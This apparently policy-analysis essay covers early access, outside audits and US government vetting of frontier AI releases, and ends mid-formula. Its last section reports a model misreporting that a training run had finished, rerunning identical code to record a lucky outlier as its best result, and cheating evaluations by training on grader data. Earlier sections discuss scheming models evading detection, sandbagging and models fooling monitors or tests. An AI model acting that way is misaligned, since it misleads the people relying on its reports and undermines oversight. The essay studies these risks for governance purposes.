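OpenAI took a middle course with GPT-6 Astra by holding back only the model's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Most users get the model quickly, and a trusted group gets a longer head start only in the field where early release is most dangerous. Security firms outside that group still lose out. A government could choose the group instead, as in the White House's trusted partner programme, but the chosen firms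 would still have an advantage.

### How to measure the head start

Better data could settle much of this dispute. Suppose 200 firms apply for a preview with room for 50. The developer could choose 50 at random, then compare them with the firms that missed out. The useful measures would be new products, customers and revenue for software companies, and the number of serious flaws found and fixed for security teams.

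The comparison between firms with and without early access should continue for perhaps a year after general release. The economic case against early access would be weak if the early group's lead disappeared within weeks. But if those firms were still winning more customers a year later, even a short preview would have given them a valuable advantage.

The benefits of delay are harder to measure, because nobody can count the attacks it prevented. A reasonable substitute is to measure the share of serious flaws found during the private period that defenders fixed before attackers could get a comparable model. If that share were small, the delay would have done little to improve safety.

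Regulators could check for trading on early knowledge by comparing each person's trades with the date they learned of a finding. They would need discovery dates that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far kept private but could share confidentially.

Reviews would be the easiest to check. Invited and uninvited reviewers could score the same version on the same tasks, and the invited reviewers could then repeat the tasks on the released version. This would help distinguish a reviewer's bias from a change in the product. Developers could also publish how often they invite back people who criticized their last model.

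## The case for independent evaluation before release

Supporters of independent evaluation want someone other than the developer to check its judgement about whether a model is safe to sell. Choosing early customers by lottery would make access fairer, but it would not provide that check. At a minimum, supporters want outsiders to test a model before ordinary customers get it. Some also want outside scrutiny before the developer's own staff start using it.

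Their argument has four premises:

- Developers profit from releasing models.
- Developers hold most of the evidence about whether a model is safe.
- A model can do harm while only the company is using it.
- Outsiders can correct a developer's mistakes only if they see the model in time.

Someone could accept all four and still be unsure when the testing should happen, because only some of them bear on timing.

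### When outsiders should test

The most familiar argument for independent evaluation is that developers have a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers are trying to move fast and win customers while deciding whether their models are too risky to release. Managers may press a safety team to narrow its tests or approve a model early. Close colleagues also tend to keep their doubts to themselves, which would be a problem even if no money were involved.

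Developers have reason to be careful, because a disastrous release could ruin a company, and OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned launch. But a company can lose no more than it owns, and a large cyberattack could do far more damage than that to other people. A developer that weighs only its own losses will therefore take too many risks.

This would matter less if outsiders could check the developer's work. Brundage and colleagues found that in late 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. System cards often omitted the testers' methods and sometimes their names, so readers could not tell whether a company had softened or withheld a bad result. The paper predicts that non-public information will become more important, partly because developers will keep some dangerous models to themselves and partly because more capable models may deceive testers or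 underperform on purpose.

The profit motive and the private evidence are good reasons for an outside check, but an evaluator could do that a month after release. The reason to test before general release is that a developer can withdraw a model from sale but cannot undo what criminals have already done with it. According to Brundage and colleagues, early testing by the British and American governments has also found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

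The dangers of internal use are a reason to evaluate models well before general release. Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, focus on two scenarios. In one, a company uses a "scheming" model, which secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend, for AI research, and the model gains resources while avoiding detection. In the other, AI speeds up a company's research so much that the company accumulates great power before the public or the government notices. A test just before general release would come too late to prevent either.

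A test before internal use is harder to specify. The worst faults of Claude Mythos Preview appeared only after Anthropic's staff began using it, and outsiders given the same 24 hours would probably have missed them too. Companies also keep retraining internal models and returning them to use. Charnock and colleagues conclude that there is probably no natural moment to report on these models, and a one-off test would have the same problem. The risks of internal use are therefore a better argument for ongoing oversight of the company than for a single test before staff get access.

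### Apollo Research's framework for internal models

Stix and colleagues published their framework in April 2025, after examining more than 20 legal texts on AI and the rules for other hazardous products, such as biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides. Makers of these products face restrictions during research as well as at the point of sale. Stix and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, so that one may catch what another misses.

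Before internal use, the company would test a model for scheming and check that it could control a scheming model. It would set rules on who could use the model and for what, giving more access to people who needed it and perhaps requiring security clearance. Two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, would supervise these decisions and enforce the rules.

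The company would also write a system card before internal use, rather than at release, and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. It would agree on emergency plans with governments in case the other protections failed.

These recommendations would let officials learn about a model much earlier than they usually do. But none of the five headline recommendations requires an outsider to do the testing. The recommendations are also addressed to companies, which could ignore them. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments might offer energy supplies or better security in return for information about internal models, giving companies a reason to cooperate even without a law.

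### Four kinds of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues are more specific about what outsiders should learn. They sort the information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

A developer would explain how the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones and report their scores on a few tests of programming and AI research. It would also report what share of the computing power it uses to run models goes to internal ones. A sudden rise in that share could be an early sign that the company is automating its research.

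The usage questions cover which tasks models do and how long they work without human direction, from seconds to days. Developers would also report what proportion of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. A bad change to those systems could affect every later model.

Under safety mitigations, the developer would describe how it monitors internal models and whether it has tested that monitoring by trying to get the models to fool it. Under governance, the developer would describe which uses it forbids, who has access, how staff can report problems and what it does when a model misbehaves.

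Publishing all this could do some harm. Figures on computing power might reveal a new training run to rivals, who might then speed up their own work. A detailed account of the monitoring could help an attacker, or the model itself, to evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish short summaries and send the sensitive details in confidence to regulators or trusted evaluators. They admit that a company with poor practices would still be embarrassed, and that a duty to publish might discourage companies from looking closely for faults.

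The paper picks out four questions for companies that find the whole list too demanding. What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and how would it respond? How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones? What safeguards do the internal models have? How much of the change to its training systems do experts review? Developers would update their answers every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change in how they use the models.

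The proposal's main weakness, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, is that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. That deterrent works only if the truth eventually comes out, and a company that keeps a model internal has a good chance of hiding the model's faults. Disclosure gives outsiders more evidence, but the developer still chooses which evidence they see.

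### Audits of the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check that evidence. The auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with the relevant standards. They would look at deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

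Independent auditors would examine the company as a whole because an accurate report on one model can be misleading. An auditor might find a public chatbot well controlled and never see an internal model with far wider permissions. Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may help carry them out as part of an agent that breaks the task into harmless-looking steps.

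The paper sets out four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | What it could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with and without filters; some internal documents and interviews | $300,000–$600,000 | Deliberate concealment; models the company has not disclosed |
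| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the inner workings of key systems; training logs, decision records and wider interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | The inner workings of all models; authority to examine any decision or system | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
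| 4: very high | Continuous | Full access, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. Level 1 audits had already begun, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first.

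The cost estimates are very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. The paper has more than 40 authors, and some work for organizations that already assess AI models or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. They know the field well, but they stand to gain if independent audits become common.

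### What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator outside a company can still depend on it. How independent the evaluator is depends on who pays for the work, who chooses the evaluator, what the evaluator can see, how long the work lasts and who can block publication of the results.

Payment is the obvious threat to evaluators' independence. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors regardless of what they find, but an evaluator may still go easy on a company in the hope of another contract. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Financial rules often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. That limit would be hard to apply to auditors of frontier AI, who have very few possible clients. Brundage and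 colleagues call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors, and would not let the audited company pay for a level 3 audit.

A company that chooses its own auditor can shop around for a lenient one. Standard contracts would make this harder by giving every auditor the same minimum access and duty to report. A more direct solution would be for a regulator or oversight body to assign the auditor. At level 4, several teams selected independently of one another would check the same company.

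Even an evaluator with no ties to the developer can do little without good access. Someone who can only send questions to a model has to take the developer's word for how it was trained and who uses it internally. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to test versions without safeguards, interview staff and confirm that the version they tested is the one the developer uses or sells. The developer should not see the test questions or train on them without permission, since a model trained on them may pass the test without being any safer.

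What evaluators can do with that access is limited by how long they have it. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, about as long as a short level 1 audit. That may be enough time to find an obvious dangerous ability, but it is not enough to establish whether a company follows its own safety rules from one month to the next.

The last test of independence is whether the developer can veto publication. It is reasonable to let a company correct factual errors or remove trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues would allow both, and would record the company's objections so that readers could see how the auditor handled them. OpenAI's published contract terms give the company much more power, because testers need its written approval before they publish. Testers bound by such terms can still help fix a model, but if they publish nothing, the public cannot tell whether the results were good or the company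 blocked them.

### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois all regulate the internal use of frontier models to some extent, but none of them requires an outsider to test a model before its release.

Most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their controls (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

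The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess these risks. When the company releases a model, it must also summarize how much outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum, so a company could apparently comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. The law does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which supports Charnock and colleagues' argument that a written record discourages lying.

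New York's law is very similar. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must have a plan for the risks of internal use and send regular summaries of their assessments to a state office. Developers need the office's agreement to report less often than every three months, whereas California developers can set another reasonable schedule themselves. Earlier drafts included third-party audits, but legislators dropped them from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

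Illinois went further with SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The annual audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

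The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy, from which it may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations.

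The Illinois audit covers internal deployment, because the auditor checks the company's compliance with rules that apply to it. But the audit doesn't test each new model. It could take place months after a release, and a developer could pass by following an undemanding framework. Illinois also falls well short of what Brundage and colleagues would like on how auditors are chosen and paid.

It is unclear whether the European Union's AI Act applies to a model that never leaves the company. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* presents arguments on both sides without settling the question. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper attribute such gaps to assumptions borrowed from product regulation. Those rules tend to treat development and deployment as separate stages, with legal duties starting when a product enters the market, but an AI model may already be doing important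 work by then.

The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets them do this themselves. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to requiring an outside test before release. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks on a very large scale. Exceptions apply, for example, if the model is as safe as one already assessed or if the company searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The code also covers some internal use. One measure, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires developers to report how they have used a model, including to develop or oversee other models.

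### Delay, leaks and false assurance

Outside testing takes time, and a long delay to Mythos Preview would have cost defenders much of their head start on attackers.

Brundage and colleagues propose avoiding much of the delay by spreading the work out. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as security and management once or twice a year, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger a shorter review. Software would monitor anything that changes daily. Evaluators can also start by testing early checkpoints. Some delay would remain, because nobody can test an ability before a model has it. But a developer could give the model to defenders while the evaluator was still working. Delay is also a reason to apply the same rule to every developer, so that careful companies don't fall behind careless ones.

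Leaks are a harder problem, because every evaluator is another person who could steal a model or trade on an unannounced discovery. An auditor who works for several developers can share good safety practices among them, but might also reveal their secrets. Companies already handle similar risks during mergers, when small teams examine a rival's confidential records under strict controls. AI evaluators could work on monitored computers at the developer's offices, each seeing only part of the material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried technology that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For now, protecting frontier models would depend mostly on contracts, supervision and trust.

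There may also be too few qualified auditors. Many of the best candidates have worked for AI companies and own shares in them, so strict independence rules would exclude much of the available expertise. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees work on narrow technical questions if they disclosed their interests. Specialists from several organizations could share one audit. The shortage would be less serious if only the few leading developers needed the deeper audits, but severe if governments suddenly required them for every model.

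The objection that should probably worry supporters most is false assurance. A company could advertise that its model had passed an audit, and customers might not ask what the auditor had checked. Financial auditors have long had this problem, since the public tends to think an audit rules out fraud. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state its level, its exclusions and the conditions under which its conclusions hold. If the company changed the model or gave it new tools, the finding could lapse until someone rechecked it. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation for poor work.

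Clear labels would help regulators and large customers, who have reason to read them. They would help ordinary users less, and they cannot make a test reliable if the model recognizes it and behaves well as a result. In a level 1 report, evaluators could honestly say only that they had found no sign of a particular danger in the few weeks they had.

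## The case for government control of early access

Supporters of government control think that if a model could help someone attack a country's essential systems, a public authority should decide which banks, hospitals or power companies get it first. Anthropic made that decision itself for Claude Mythos Preview. An outside evaluator can report what a model can do, but has no authority to decide who gets it first.

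Supporters of government control believe that some abilities are a matter of national security, whoever built the model. A hostile state could use a model that finds unknown flaws in operating systems just as easily as a software company could. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to partly agree, since they told the US government about the encryption weaknesses before the public.

Governments also have information that developers lack. An intelligence agency may know which networks a foreign state has already broken into, or that criminals are preparing to attack a particular kind of hospital equipment. It often cannot share this without exposing how it found out. A developer that relies on its own tests and public information could therefore leave the organizations in most danger out of early access.

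Another argument concerns who has the right to choose who gets early access. If a model can find flaws in banking software and only a few banks can have it in the first month, customers of the other banks face more risk and had no say in the decision. A developer has commercial reasons to favour large customers, which usually have good security teams already. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners of Project Glasswing. A government could give small banks early access because their customers need protection too, and voters can remove a government that chooses badly.

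These arguments apply only to models with dangerous abilities, not to choices such as which law firm should try a better legal assistant first. They also support government advice almost as well as government control. An agency could warn a developer that certain hospitals are at risk, then let the company decide who gets early access. Control is better only if officials would decide competently and fairly, and if developers would ignore the advice or the advice would reveal too much. The United States tested this in 2026.

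### The executive order of 2 June

The American system began with *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

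Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered and give the government access to it. The developer and the government then choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

News reports differ on when the government gets access. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a period of up to 30 days before "broader release", while Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes up to 30 days before release. The order itself more specifically gives the government up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", so the government's period comes before partners get the model, not just before general release.

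The order sets no limit on how long the partners' preview can last. The government could have a model for 30 days and partners could have it for another two months before the public got it. The order also sets no minimum for the government's access, so a developer could offer only a few days. It doesn't restrict the developer's own staff, who can use the model throughout.

The order partly follows the argument for protecting smaller institutions. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The clearinghouse could be useful, since Glasswing's partners were already finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them.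 Without coordination, ten firms with the same model might each report the same flaw to a program's maintainers.

The order rules out using its framework to create a mandatory licence for AI models. Like most executive orders, it also states that it gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government in court.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

The government soon used compulsion too. In June, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a directive barred foreign nationals from using them, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan report that the Commerce Department imposed the ban through export controls, citing national security. Anthropic disputed the decision but took both models offline, presumably because it could not quickly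 separate foreign nationals from its other users. The controls ended on 30 June, after weeks of negotiation.

If officials had reason to think that a foreign intelligence service was about to exploit the models, this was a good use of government power, because no evaluator could have ordered it. But it was a blunt measure that stopped people from using Fable, the public version, as well as Mythos, which some security teams relied on. Outsiders cannot tell whether the danger justified this, because they cannot see the intelligence, if there was any.

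It was also unclear who was in charge. Amazon contacted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with concerns about safety at Anthropic, although he does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). One Axios source considered Bessent "the more reasonable actor" compared with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had openly disliked Anthropic. Amazon's concerns may have been sincere, but it builds models that compete with Anthropic's while also selling Anthropic's models through its cloud service. With a published procedure, developers would at least know who receives such complaints and how to answer them.

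### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June, while Anthropic's two models were still offline, OpenAI announced that only a small group of trusted partners would get GPT-5.6 at first. Constantin reported at the time that about 20 firms took part. The restriction covered the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna.

OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was doing this at the government's request. The framework did not exist yet, so the two sides improvised. OpenAI sent officials customer names and received feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan. The company expected to add more names the following week.

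OpenAI accepted the arrangement because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. But it said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, security teams and partners abroad.

The point about security teams is serious, because OpenAI reported that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a full working attack on its own. If OpenAI was right, every week of the preview kept a mostly defensive tool from people who needed it.

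But OpenAI was judging a product that it wanted to sell. It also conceded that its thresholds could not capture every way someone might combine the model with other tools. Government testers may know of attack methods that a company's tests leave out, which is one of the better reasons to give them access first.

OpenAI called its participation voluntary, in contrast to what had happened that month to Anthropic, its main competitor. There is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI with export controls, but they may not have needed to, since OpenAI could see what had happened to Anthropic.

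### Does the White House choose the partners?

By July the government's role seemed to be growing. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had begun to decide which organizations could use the newest models. Its two sources said the companies had previously made this choice themselves. One of them expected future previews to need explicit government approval for each partner, which left the future of Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme in doubt. Another person familiar with the matter said the new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, would put the White House in charge of these approvals.

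A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official said that testing and meetings were voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the ...".

The denial and the report could both be accurate, because a company might choose its launch date while the government vetted its partners. Later evidence supports CNBC on the vetting. In October, a lawsuit required the government to list its records on the framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes 28 messages to AI developers, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify partners "cleared for pre-release access". The earliest is dated the day before OpenAI announced its preview. So the government cleared individual firms. The list does not show whether the government turned any away, or what would have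 happened if a developer had ignored it.

The government said it withheld these messages because the partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. This weakens the argument that governments would choose more fairly than companies. If officials start from developers' customer lists, a community bank that is not on one may never be considered. Officials would mostly be checking the companies' choices rather than finding the organizations in greatest need.

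Vetting would also achieve less if attackers could get a similar model elsewhere. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) that had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, wrote that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down". This is a strong argument against long delays but a weaker one against short delays, because even a few weeks could let defenders fix some flaws before a rival model appeared.

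### The unpublished framework

An administration official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On 4 August, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended a briefing in Washington (Fortune, 2026).

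CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still not public. That month more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. In their letter, which Semafor obtained, they argued that the government has a "fundamental responsibility" to share the terms on which it reviews models.

Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that had read the rules were big, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A company that knows the rules can plan a launch around them, while a smaller rival might not know whether its model is covered. Some smaller developers said in Fortune (2026) that they also worried that safety rules written with a few dominant firms would entrench those firms' closed models.

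The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for disclosure of the framework, its legal authority and the names of the companies involved. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out the group's case. The group supports rigorous safety testing, but objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. It also accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology.

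In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. But on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found, only seven of which contain the framework, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported. The government pointed to a draft executive order from May for the legal authority, but withheld that too.

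The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited commercial confidentiality, the privacy of legal and presidential advice, and a law on sharing cybersecurity information. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

Some of this secrecy is sensible. Developers could train a model to score below the threshold if they knew the tests, and a public list of partners would show attackers where to find the most powerful models. These reasons do not obviously apply to the rules for choosing partners. For example, a bank can know that it needs a security team of a certain size without learning anything about the NSA's tests.

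### Criteria and appeals

Companies that want to become trusted partners have had little guidance on how to qualify. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but firms were confused about how to get it. The order states only the programme's aims, and almost any large company could claim to promote secure innovation or strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

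A firm denied early access has no public way to appeal. The order gives it no enforceable right. Under the government's official position, decisions about releases rest entirely with the companies, so the firm has no government decision to challenge. The developer can reply that it was following the government's advice.

Critics therefore see a licensing system without the usual protections. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was using existing laws to create a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, complained of an informal licensing system with "no consistent rules". Roytburg and Nolan also note that the administration had moved far from its position on its first day in office, when it scrapped a Biden-era rule that made AI companies send officials their safety tests. It had considered the rule too burdensome.

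Developers do not offer rejected firms a formal appeal either. But a firm that Anthropic rejects can try OpenAI. A government that vets the partners of every leading developer could shut a firm out of all their previews at once, so a mistake or a political grudge would do more damage.

The government could fix much of this without revealing anything sensitive. It could publish its criteria, how many firms it has accepted and rejected, and the average wait. It could also give each rejected firm its reasons in confidence and let the firm appeal to officials who have security clearance and took no part in the first decision.

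### American testing before British testing

A different problem arose in September from a request that US agencies test new models before the UK AI Security Institute, which also tests American models before their release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the framework's effect on sharing models with foreign governments among the matters its secrecy leaves unresolved.

The United States has a plausible reason to get access first. If a model can find a weakness in American military networks, officials would want to know before any other government, even a close ally, uses the model. The developers are also American companies, subject to American law.

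The harm depends on how long Britain has to wait. If the US took its full 30 days and the developer kept its launch date, the British testers could lose most or all of their time with the model. If the developer postponed the launch to let them finish, everyone else would wait longer. A brief American check for the most sensitive abilities, followed by testing in both countries at once, would largely avoid both problems.

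British testing is also valuable because the institute does not answer to the White House, so it could report a fault that American officials had missed or chosen not to mention. It also has far more money than its American counterpart, whose independence has come into question.

### Who directs the American testers

The US testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, has changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. In April the department hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has since filled in. The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. These details come from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press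 story on ABC News.

In June, officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The centre was still not publishing them in November.

The White House then took closer control of the centre's staff. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross's office also received the developers' customer lists. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials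 had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Explaining the change, a White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to decisions about AI. Other supporters told the Associated Press that the change could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. In an emergency, it would help if the people testing a model could quickly reach the people able to restrict it.

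Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Officials could also skew findings against a company that the administration disliked. CAISI is fairly independent of developers because, unlike most private evaluators, it does not rely on them for income. But it is not very independent of the White House, because it depends on political leaders who want American AI companies to succeed and who have been in open conflict with at least one of them.

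A tester under political control can still be trustworthy. The Associated Press compares CAISSI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars to see how well they protect people. That agency is also part of the executive branch, but it publishes its crash data, so carmakers and independent engineers can challenge its conclusions. Some of CAISSI's findings would help attackers, so it could not publish everything. It could still publish which models it tested, for how long and whether it recommended changes, and give the full results to congressional committees with the right clearance.

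The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI, but said Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked a council of science advisers for a report on the risks.

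## Do AI companies' staff overestimate what they build?

The people who build a model know it better than anyone else, but they may overestimate it. Many of them own shares in their company, and people who expect little of AI rarely go to work for an AI developer. Outside testing would matter less if the builders judged their model accurately.

Anthropic has published some of the most useful evidence on this question. In early 2026 it asked staff what Claude Mythos Preview could do, then looked into some of their claims.

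### What 18 Anthropic staff thought of Mythos Preview

Anthropic turned to its staff partly because its formal tests had become too easy. It had used a set of automated research tasks to rule out dangerous abilities, reasoning that a model that failed them could not do much to speed up AI research. Recent models pass nearly all of the tasks, so Anthropic can no longer use them to rule out those abilities.

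In the survey of 18 staff, one person thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. Staff also reported that the model had serious weaknesses in managing vague, week-long tasks on its own, understanding the company's priorities and checking its work.

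Seventeen of the 18 respondents did not think the model was ready to replace a junior colleague, which is not what one would expect from a company full of enthusiasts. Anthropic suspects that even the few high answers would have come down if it had discussed them with the respondents, as happened with its previous model, but it did not do so this time. Questioning only the people who gave high answers can also bias the average downward, because low answers get no chance to be revised upward.

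A survey like this is weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that also relied on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

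### Research claims that shrank

In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full sequence of events made it hard to say who deserved the credit.

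This is the most direct evidence that staff overestimate their models, but Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias because it focused on positive claims. Checking the most impressive claims will reveal exaggerations even if staff are right on average, since claims often stand out because someone overestimated. It will also miss useful ideas from the model that researchers didn't notice. To find out whether staff overestimate in general, Anthropic would need to check a random sample of the model's work, including work nobody had praised.

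The model itself may have led staff to overestimate it in some cases. Anthropic describes a session in which a user asked the model to write a technical tutorial, had it check the facts twice and still found mistakes. The model also reported that a training run had finished, because it had mistaken the run's target for its progress. The user doubted this and asked it to look again. A more trusting user would have overestimated the model.

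In another case, the model was supposed to make a program run faster. After finishing, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as its new best result. During formal tests it found two new ways to cheat, one of which was to train a forecasting program on the data the grader would use to score that program. Anthropic's checks caught these cases and the company threw out the affected scores, but staff do not have a team checking every result during their everyday work.

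### Why 4× productivity is not 4× progress

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4×. A geometric mean multiplies the answers together and takes a root, which limits the influence of a few very large ones. For example, answers of 2×, 2× and 16× have a geometric mean of 4× and an ordinary average of 6.7×. A 4× result therefore does not mean that the typical employee reported 4×.

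Staff may also have understood the question in different ways. Someone might think of a task that used to take four days and now takes one, and forget the meetings that still take as long as before. People also use AI for jobs they would not otherwise have done, such as making a chart that would have taken a day by hand. Counting that chart as a day's work overstates its value. Both errors would raise the estimate, especially soon after a new model arrives, when the tasks it sped up are fresh in people's minds.

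But even a true fourfold gain would not make AI progress four times as fast. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on coding and analysis, which a model makes ten times faster, and 10 hours in meetings or waiting for experiments. The same work now takes 13 hours, so the researcher is only about three times as productive. Limited computing power also holds back the company as a whole, because researchers have to test promising ideas on a large scale. And each extra hour of research tends to yield a little less than the one before.

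Anthropic cares about the difference because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. It estimated that reaching 2× through staff productivity alone would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40×. A simple formula illustrates what that implies. It is an illustration, not Anthropic's own model. Suppose the pace of progress grows as productivity uplift raised to some power *a*:

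pace of progress = uplift^*a*

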